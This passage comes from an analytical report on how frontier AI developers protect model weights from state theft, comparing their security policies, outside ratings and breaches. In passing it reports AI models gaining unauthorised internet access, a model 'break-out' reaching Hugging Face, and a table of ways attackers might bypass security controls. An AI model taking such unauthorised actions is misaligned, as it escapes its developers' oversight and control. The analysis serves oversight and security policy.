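Version 3.4 made the second test harder to meet by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. Suppose progress would have slowed by half for other reasons, but AI help kept it at its old speed. That would have counted as a doubling under version 3.1 but does not under version 3.4, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, not AI help that merely keeps progress steady.

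Anthropic says it has met this harder test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

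Under version 2.2, the same finding would very probably have made ASL-4 security the minimum. The old test used a different measure, but it too asked whether progress had doubled or was likely to, and it also counted projections. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan contains two main measures against theft:

- It will "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on how to achieve unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
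- It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI.

Neither commits the company to a level of protection. Anthropic says it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

The recommendation to the industry goes much further. A developer should be able to argue strongly that theft of its weights will not make anyone, including groups backed by "top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also wants protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. ASL-3 in version 2.2 did not cover these insiders.

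SL4 looks too low for that argument because, as with Hobbhahn's condition, a model that can automate AI research would probably attract the top-priority operations that SL4 is not meant to stop.

The recommendation also includes an exemption under which developers and states bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The AI Futures Project disagrees, since its plan would protect the weights from states even under a treaty.

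Can meeting the threshold ever force Anthropic to slow down? An appendix describes two situations in which it would:

1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

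Neither description covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the case the rewrite was meant for. The first situation seems remote while the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic expect fully automated AI research by 2028. A third clause is easier to trigger but weaker. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so. A rival that reached SL4 at low cost would therefore put some pressure on Anthropic.

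The policy is firmer about disclosure. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends for the industry. Anthropic published a report describing its current protection in August 2026, so the next is due by February 2027. If the next report covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions, at least one independent reviewer must see the full text and publish an assessment. That report will be the one to read for judging Anthropic on state theft, because the company should have to say in it how its security compares with SL4.

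### The security goals in the roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to publicly grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it failed to reach them.

Anthropic's main security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements to its internal systems by 1 July 2027. The public summary of the goal does not name an attacker or a RAND level, so outsiders cannot tell whether the finished work should stop a state. Some of this vagueness is excusable, since a detailed list would help attackers, and all full-time employees can read the full version. The "strong majority" target is harder to defend, because Anthropic introduces the goal by saying that security depends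 on the weakest link, and completing most of the list could leave that link unchanged.

A second goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to move towards "eyes on everything". This means keeping the central records described in the policy and using AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage and tampering with training. It could help against a state that has recruited an employee, if someone acts on the AI's alerts before the weights are stolen.

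Anthropic's "moonshot" projects had the most direct connection to state attackers, and the company revised them most often. *Previous goals* preserves the first version of the goal, which listed seven candidate projects. They included a small mock research environment under extreme security, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a trial in which even researchers would use models only through software interfaces, without handling the raw weights. Anthropic chose the mock environment and added provable inference, a way of proving that an output came from a particular set of weights. Provable inference would reveal that somebody had secretly swapped or altered a model, but it would not stop a thief from copying one.

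The roadmap's log records these changes to the security goals in 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Anthropic plans to choose and start one to three moonshot projects by 1 April |
| 2 April | It has started two. The first phase of the mock environment, an inventory of components with estimates of cost and time, is due on 15 May; a prototype of provable inference is due on 30 September |
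| 5 May | It moves the first phase to 30 September and shifts resources to "Leveling up across the board" |
| 29 July | It corrects a typing error that had given the new deadline as 15 September |
| 19 October | It declares both projects broadly achieved and removes the moonshot goal; it adds the physical security of data centres and platform security to "Leveling up" |

In May, Anthropic sensibly justified the delay on the grounds that ordinary hardening would do more for safety in the near term. It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". This matters more for SL5 than for SL4, because SL5 requires a completely isolated network for stored weights. If the company is right about both timelines, powerful AI will arrive before one of the main defences against top-priority state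 operations.

By October Anthropic sounded more optimistic. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". But the project had narrowed. The original plan included physical security to match the isolated networks, and Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised other work over this. It had also renamed provable inference "inference verification", because it now thought there were several ways to check where outputs come from.

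Anthropic has not set a new moonshot goal since October. It still promises in its policy to complete projects of this kind at the research threshold, but it could argue that two finished prototypes are enough. It has started to put some of the controls from the inventory into its working systems, which is more than the goal required, but the log does not list those controls or include a date by which they will all be in place.

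The dates fit badly with Anthropic's own forecast. In the roadmap, the company considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it lists the goals it expects to have reached by then. The list does not include "Leveling up across the board", which has a deadline nearly eight months after the company announced that it had met the threshold.

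Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. If training starts then, it will be about six months before the main security work is due.

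## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among twelve companies with such policies. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 to the industry without promising it. Its recommendation applies to AI that can fully automate AI research. OpenAI has promised to halt development at its highest danger level until it has specified suitable security, but it has not said which attackers that security should stop. Meta publishes the weights of some models, so a foreign government can download them.

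### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. The April 2025 version still appears to be current, although OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it.

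For models at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development. The controls include several layers of defence, access only for staff whose jobs require it, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, supplier vetting, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI aligns them with general standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. These standards have no equivalent to RAND's security levels, which are defined by the attacker each level should stop.

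The security requirements refer only to "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to an intelligence service. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the principles are too general to imply a security level. That seems right, since "strictly limited" access could mean ten people or a thousand, and some of RAND's experts thought that difference mattered a great deal.

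If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition requires OpenAI only to specify the controls, not to implement them, but the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether those safeguards are sufficient, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

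For theft by states, the most important category is self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this in one of two ways:

- The model is a superhuman research scientist.
- The model makes progress five times as fast as in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, achieved in four weeks.

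The second test comes late. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would advance about three generations in three months, and a state that stole the weights at any point in that time would already have a model that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, so OpenAI could be well past the point that Anthropic says it has reached while its own rules still required only High security. The first test could trigger the rule earlier, and OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical, so the accuracy of its forecasts matters a great deal.

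OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions are fairly demanding, although the last one requires little if the other company's safeguards are very weak.

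### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, for cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

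Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The two-week pause was largely a response to the July break-out that reached Hugging Face, so it might have happened even without the Critical rule.

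OpenAI can argue that this complies with its framework if the controls it announced on 7 August count as the specification the framework requires. But in 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It released Astra before making that update, and outsiders still have no general Critical standard to check the next model against.

The rule improved protection of the weights to some extent. The steps OpenAI listed on 7 August included stronger weight protection and encryption, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. The company also redesigned its research networks so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI did this mainly to contain its own models, but it should slow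 down a human thief too. A design that survives one failure has at least two barriers. RAND calls for two at SL3 and four at SL4.

OpenAI's published safety case is weaker on theft. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two pathways that safeguards must cover, both during development and before release: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. Theft of the weights is not one of them, although it would make most of the safeguards the paper describes useless. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, but a thief could train the refusals away. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

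### OpenAI's other security documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements, is more concrete about weights. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access in detail, and uses multi-person approval. It screens staff and by default restricts what can leave the environments where models run. Several of these are typical SL3 safeguards, but encryption in storage and in transit does not protect weights while chips are using them, as RAND's SL4 safeguards do. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may have such protection without mentioning it. OpenAI names no outside attacker and no RAND level here either.

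OpenAI's public statements about AGI add little. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI expects its adversaries to become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as AGI approaches. In response, it uses outside specialists to simulate attacks and AI to look for intrusions, and it has raised its maximum reward for reporting serious flaws from $20,000 to $100,000. These measures are sensible, but the post sets no security level for AGI and no point by which OpenAI must reach one. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* comes closer to naming states, since it describes sophisticated attackers "with strategic aims". It proposes six security measures to complement existing ones.

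### How Google DeepMind maps capabilities to security levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, is much clearer about security levels. It matches each of its main danger thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with a security level based on RAND's scale, and explains why it doesn't set higher ones.

| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
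|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | SL2+ | States may want it, but automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society can defend itself |
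| Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | SL3 | The speed-up comes from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful AI |

Google DeepMind created SL2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and exercises that imitate advanced hackers. RAND assigns roughly the same attackers to SL3. But Google DeepMind reserves for its own SL3 the measures to stop one person getting access alone and further measures against data leaving the network. A company at SL2+ would therefore face SL3 attackers without some of the safeguards RAND's experts thought necessary to stop them.

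The reasoning about weapons assumes that whoever steals the model will also be the one to use it. But a capable group could steal the weights and publish them, giving the model to people who could never have stolen it themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, so it is odd that the security level depends mainly on what the eventual users could steal.

The cyber recommendation also looks low. A model like Astra can find zero-days in well-protected systems, which would give a weaker attacker one of a state's main advantages. Someone who stole such a model could use it to break into other developers' systems. Defenders can use similar models to find and patch flaws first, as Google DeepMind expects, but a thief needs only one system they haven't patched.

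Once AI dramatically accelerates research, Anthropic recommends about SL4, while Google DeepMind recommends SL3 because a thief would also need the surrounding tools and workflows. That is a real obstacle for a criminal group but a smaller one for a state with its own AI industry, which could build similar tools or steal them too. Neither company recommends SL5, even for fully automated research.

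### A recommendation with exceptions

Google DeepMind does not commit to reaching these levels. It describes each one as the minimum that the frontier AI field should apply, and stresses that the whole field must take on SL4. For its own models at these thresholds, it will treat the security as acceptable if any one of these is true:

- The weights have the recommended level of protection.
- Google DeepMind judges the existing protection adequate for some other reason, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.
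- Google DeepMind judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The second condition matters most. If every developer used it, any shared level of security would pass, however low. Suppose three companies have models that can automate AI research, and all three are at SL2+. Each could conclude from the other two that its own protection was adequate. OpenAI's exception requires an announcement and better safeguards than the careless competitor has, whereas Google DeepMind needs only to match its competitors and has not promised to announce which condition it relied on.

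Google DeepMind defends the industry-wide approach by arguing that these security levels have limited social value unless everyone adopts them. This is partly true, since a state can steal from the least secure company. But one company's security still protects roughly its lead over the next company, because a state that steals the second company's model remains that far behind.

If none of the three conditions holds, the framework implies that Google DeepMind must stop both development and deployment, because the risk is unacceptable. This rule is stronger than the one for its safeguards against misuse, which apply only when it releases a model to outsiders. But Google DeepMind decides for itself whether its security is adequate. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new SL2+ standard but also criticises the company for relying on internal judgement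 with limited outside accountability.

Google DeepMind may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing the specific safeguards. Its tests include earlier alert thresholds, which should give some warning. A few months' warning is enough to add access controls, but probably not to rebuild data centres or replace suppliers. The company's AGI plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, doesn't fill this gap in the framework. The framework refers to that plan for deployment safeguards and to RAND for security levels.

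### Meta and models with public weights

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, formerly called the Frontier AI Framework, is in its second version. Meta sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a listed scenario that could end in catastrophe. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company will apply predefined measures.

Meta has changed its mind about publishing weights twice in 2026. It kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy of its earlier Llama models. In August it announced a new focus on open weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reports that the company released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of the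 more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, any government can download them, so no security level can protect that model. Publication may give a state little advantage if the model is well behind the frontier, because the state could get something similar elsewhere. But publishing a model that could automate AI research would immediately give rival states what SL4 is supposed to keep from them.

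A safety assessment of a closed model does not settle whether publishing its weights would be safe. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Some of those safeguards were part of how Meta ran the service, and people who download a model can leave such safeguards out. OpenAI states in its framework that releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, and that testers should consider what attackers could do by training the model further.

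Ordinary security still matters to Meta before it publishes a model, and matters much more if it decides not to release it. If Meta trained a model for public release and then found it too dangerous, it would immediately need strong protection for weights it had expected to give away. Judging Meta's plan therefore requires knowing which capabilities would stop it from publishing, and whether it will have strong security ready before its tests find those capabilities.

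### xAI

xAI published three versions of its framework in less than a year. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August 2025, concentrated on malicious use and loss of control, and listed information security among the wider risks it would discuss. The company claimed to have already put "appropriate information security standards" in place to protect critical information about its models. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes that claim in a review which concludes that the framework does very little to reduce risk.

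OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept in their rules, at least on paper, that better models need better protection. A company that instead says its security is already appropriate gives outsiders no next step or deadline to hold it to.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, organises its safety testing around the behaviour of individual models. xAI looks at how easily people can abuse a model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and whether it has dangerous skills such as hacking. This approach may work well for misuse, but it says little about theft. Two models that behave identically are at very different risk if one sits on a guarded server and the other on a researcher's laptop.

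### How far the promises are from SL4 and SL5

OpenAI has a rule that should stop development, but it has not defined the security needed to restart. Google DeepMind has defined the security needed, at least for SL4, but can continue development without meeting it. A company that combined OpenAI's rule with Google DeepMind's definition would have a strong commitment, close to what Hobbhahn asked for.

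| Developer | Most demanding security term | Distance from SL4 | Distance from SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research projects on extreme security, and central logs of critical development work, once AI doubles the pace of progress | Recommends about SL4 to the whole industry; does not commit to it alone | No requirement |
| OpenAI | Halt development at Critical until it has specified suitable security controls | Could require SL4, but names no level or state attacker | Could require SL5, but names no level or state attacker |
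| Google DeepMind | SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research | Recommends it to the whole field; may accept less for its own models | Not recommended at any threshold |
| Meta | Set measures for models at the critical threshold whose risk it cannot reduce | Out of reach for any model whose weights it publishes | Out of reach for any model whose weights it publishes |
| xAI | Security standards that it called appropriate in August 2025 | No promise of SL4 in that claim | No promise of SL5 in that claim |

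## How well the leading developers are protected now

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably stop most criminal groups from stealing their weights, but probably not a leading state that makes a serious attempt. The public evidence consists of outside ratings, remarks by former officials, Anthropic's own reports and several break-ins. The most direct evidence would be a realistic test in which the defenders try to steal the weights themselves, but neither company has published the results of one.

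### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that stopping China would take far more. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser. She led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), so she knows better than most people what a state can do. Neuberger doesn't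 place either company on RAND's scale, but she thinks they could do a lot more and should be required to. She contrasts what they say about the danger with what they spend on security.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the reviews, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating. An outside reviewer can compare a company's published controls with RAND's lists and talk to people who have worked there, but can't check whether a control is switched on everywhere or look for a forgotten copy of the weights. The rating could be too low or too high, because RAND may have missed good controls that Anthropic doesn't disclose, or flaws that only an insider could find.

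The objection matters much less for the comparison with SL4, because Anthropic says its security is not designed to stop states that target it. The company's rules may also explain why the rating is "just below" SL3, since ASL-3 does not cover insiders whom SL3 should stop. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard and still fall short of RAND's. OpenAI has not published a similar list of excluded attackers, so judgements about OpenAI depend more on the reviews and on people like Rosen.

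Other outsiders have reached similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, puts frontier companies at broadly SL3. Their agreement adds only a little confidence, since outsiders tend to rely on the same public documents and small circle of current and former staff.

Earlier judgements were harsher. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and found some of the top laboratories badly protected against espionage. Gladstone also wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*, so its 2024 finding and that report's claim of Chinese infiltration come from the same researchers. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalls that the team had two part-time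 members in 2022. Reaching roughly SL3 four years later is substantial progress, although the models have also become much more valuable targets.

### Anthropic's account of its own defences

Anthropic has described its weight security in two reports, its *Risk Report* (2026) from February and a second one from August. Anthropic assessed itself in both, with full access to its own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of it but had not.

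ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, summarises the August appendix on weights. Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that higher bar, including itself. In February it had written that defending against such attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

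Anthropic's admission about its own security is strong evidence, because the company knows its systems and has little to gain from making them sound weaker than they are. Its statement about other developers is closer to an informed guess, because it cannot inspect their networks. It also has a motive to describe the shortfall as shared, since that makes its own easier to excuse.

According to Faisal, the August statement applies to models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. These include one Anthropic calls Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use. The gap therefore covers the unreleased models most worth stealing.

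In February, Anthropic sorted attacks into six categories: compromised staff devices, supply chains, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have) and copying data out. None matches RAND's category of human intelligence, which covers methods such as bribery and extortion. The omission is consistent with Anthropic's decision to exclude sophisticated insiders, but it leaves out the methods an intelligence service would use to recruit one.

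Anthropic lists ten notable controls. The table groups them by purpose, and the last column gives one plausible way a state could get past each group.

| Controls | What they make harder | A possible way round |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys; access from approved devices only; hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts; refusal of sensitive requests from unapproved networks | Using stolen passwords or login tokens | Taking over an approved laptop while its owner is logged in |
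| Pre-approved software only on staff devices | Running malware | Using a zero-day in an approved program |
| Approval by a second employee for access to weights | Theft by one insider or through one hijacked account | Recruiting two people, or deceiving the one who approves |
| Separated networks; restrictions on where cloud storage can hold weights | Moving from a minor system to a sensitive one; copying weights to an outside account | Using a zero-day in the cloud platform that enforces the separation |
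| Limits on outgoing data; central logs with automated detection of anomalies | Copying terabytes quickly or unnoticed | Copying slowly, in traffic that looks normal |

A criminal group would have to defeat several of these measures at once. Four of the ten deal with stolen credentials, which makes sense for a company mainly worried about criminals. Approval by more than one person is a typical SL3 safeguard. The limit on outgoing data resembles an SL4 safeguard, but RAND wants hardware to enforce it, while Anthropic describes network-level restrictions. An attacker who took control of the network equipment might be able to lift them. At SL4, RAND also recommends protecting weights while chips are using them, which none of the ten measures does. Anthropic may have other controls it has not listed.

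How much the data limit helps depends on the transfer rate it allows, which Anthropic left out of the list. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy a ten-terabyte model in about 28 hours. Under the limit that *AI 2040* proposes, copying it would take almost four months. A security team might well miss a day-long intrusion, but it has a good chance of noticing one that lasts four months.

Anthropic listed the same ten controls in August as in February, although its models had become far better at hacking in the meantime. The company could still have strengthened each control without changing the list.

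Redactions make the list harder to assess. In February, one control, the rule about approval by a second employee, had a visible redaction. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redactions are defensible because publishing weaknesses would help attackers, but readers have to treat any of the ten controls as possibly flawed.

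### Why Anthropic expects defence to get harder

Anthropic gave three reasons in August for expecting the problem to grow. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI capabilities are improving faster than defences, which makes motivated attackers more sophisticated. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company blocks easier ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by verifying customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

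Anthropic has some control over how many providers it uses. It could keep its most capable models on a few well-protected clusters, though that would somewhat reduce its capacity. It has little control over the pace of AI progress. Defenders can also use better models to find and patch flaws, but they have to fix every serious flaw that could give an attacker access to the weights, and replacing vulnerable hardware takes much longer than finding a new way to attack it.

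In May 2025 Anthropic excluded many insiders from scope, partly because it considered misuse more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft. The argument about incentives weakens that reason. If Anthropic makes jailbreaks and distillation much harder, theft becomes a relatively more likely route to misuse, which would be a reason to bring those insiders back into scope.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

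ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate spies, but critics have argued that Anthropic cannot meet even this standard because of where it keeps its weights. According to the February report, its main models are available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as well as directly from Anthropic. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, and their staff can get physically close to the machines that run Claude. The critics therefore think a determined espionage team inside one of these companies could probably copy the weights, even if Anthropic's own systems were very secure.

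An Anthropic employee replied in an online discussion that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against every group the standard covers and broadly in line with its letter and spirit. The employee included in those groups people at partner companies who had physical access to machines but no authorised access to weights. The two sides read the standard in much the same way on that point but disagree about whether the partners' controls are good enough.

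The reply does not settle that question, and the employee added that the judgement was not theirs to make and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. The critics could not inspect the partners' data centres either. Answering the question would require an audit that covers the cloud companies, including how they protect weights in use on a chip.

Compliance with ASL-3 has also become harder to check since February 2026. Earlier versions of ASL-3 combined a general goal with a list of required controls, but Anthropic dropped the list as "overly rigid". Someone checking compliance now has to decide whether the weights are "highly protected" without a checklist.

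Some of Anthropic's models run under much tighter conditions. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and its users all need a security clearance and must work inside accredited networks. In February, the most capable Claude Gov models were based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold through ordinary commercial clouds. Guarding the government copy closely does little to keep Sonnet 4.5's abilities from a foreign state, because that state could steal the commercial copy instead.

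### Break-ins and unauthorised access

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential for sending requests to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of the model's hacking abilities. The Week's *AI arms race* (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. According to ai.rud.is, the August report states that nobody accessed weights or customer data.

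The contractors could use the model but not copy it, so the incident is not evidence that they could have stolen the weights. It is more useful as evidence about detection, because Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had already been reachable for about two weeks. In two weeks, a thief with access to the weights could copy a ten-terabyte model over a connection of a little over eight megabytes per second. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than a vendor's platform, but it hasn't published how quickly it would notice an attempt to copy them.

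Outside companies were involved in other failures too. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests to traffic from its human feedback vendors. The setting that turned the classifiers off also turned off the logging of flagged requests, which helps explain why nobody noticed for so long. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three incidents of unauthorised access by the company's models to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment that let the models reach the internet. These failures did not expose weights, but a state looking for a way in would be interested in a developer that gives many outside companies access and can take months to notice that a control is off.

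The known break-ins at OpenAI came from people outside the company. According to Attack Surface AI, a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. There were three of them, according to the headline of CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). By comparison, a developer at SL3 on RAND's scale should withstand ten experienced professionals working for several months.

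That comparison makes OpenAI look worse than it should. The attack was part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), and researchers in such a programme don't have to fear arrest or hide their tracks as carefully as a thief. Breaking into a company's systems is also only the first step in stealing its weights, which should be behind several more barriers. The break-in still supports the view that OpenAI is not far above SL3, since a small team got through at least one layer of security.

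It also suggests that RAND's attacker classes, which date from 2024, need updating. With a model that is very good at hacking, three people or a criminal group with a million dollars can do work that used to need a larger team. A company could keep all its SL3 safeguards and still gradually stop meeting SL3, because the criminals it has to stop are getting better.

States have the same tools. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays unnamed US officials' account that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI-powered tool called Artex against several American government agencies. The hackers are suspected of breaching systems including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. If the officials are right, a company that has only recently reached about SL3 has little reason to expect to do better than those agencies.

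Besides a chatbot without safeguards, a thief might get a model that can help break some encryption. In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten some encryption systems. A state that stole the models responsible might be able to reproduce the discoveries and use them on encrypted data it has already collected.

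### No publicly known theft by a state

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier developer's weights, even after the incidents that became public in 2026. How reassuring this is depends on who the thief would be.

If a leaker or an activist publishes the weights, people find out about the theft, as they did when copies of Meta's and Mistral's models spread online. It is therefore very likely that nobody has published the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. A criminal who tried to sell the weights or demanded a ransom would also run a high risk of exposure.

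A state that stole a model would probably run it in secret. The public would find out only if the developer or an intelligence agency detected the theft and somebody then disclosed it. Companies do not always disclose what they find, and the public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI more than a year later. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to stay silent too, such as protecting a source.

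Let *s* be the probability, before taking the silence into account, that a state has stolen a leading model, and *d* the probability that the public would have heard about it. After hearing nothing, the probability of a theft is

*s*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *sd*).

Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen weights, and thinks the public would hear about one such theft in ten, should lower that estimate to about 47 percent when there are no public reports of one. If the public would hear about eight in ten, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the secrecy that RAND's national security experts described suggests that the public would hear about few thefts, so the lack of public reports should barely change anyone's estimate.

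## What reaching SL4 and SL5 would require

A developer at about SL3 today could add some of the missing safeguards within a year, but not SL5 buildings or chips, because builders and chip makers need years of notice. A company that waits to order these until it has a model worth a top-priority state operation to steal will get them too late.

### The SL5 standard

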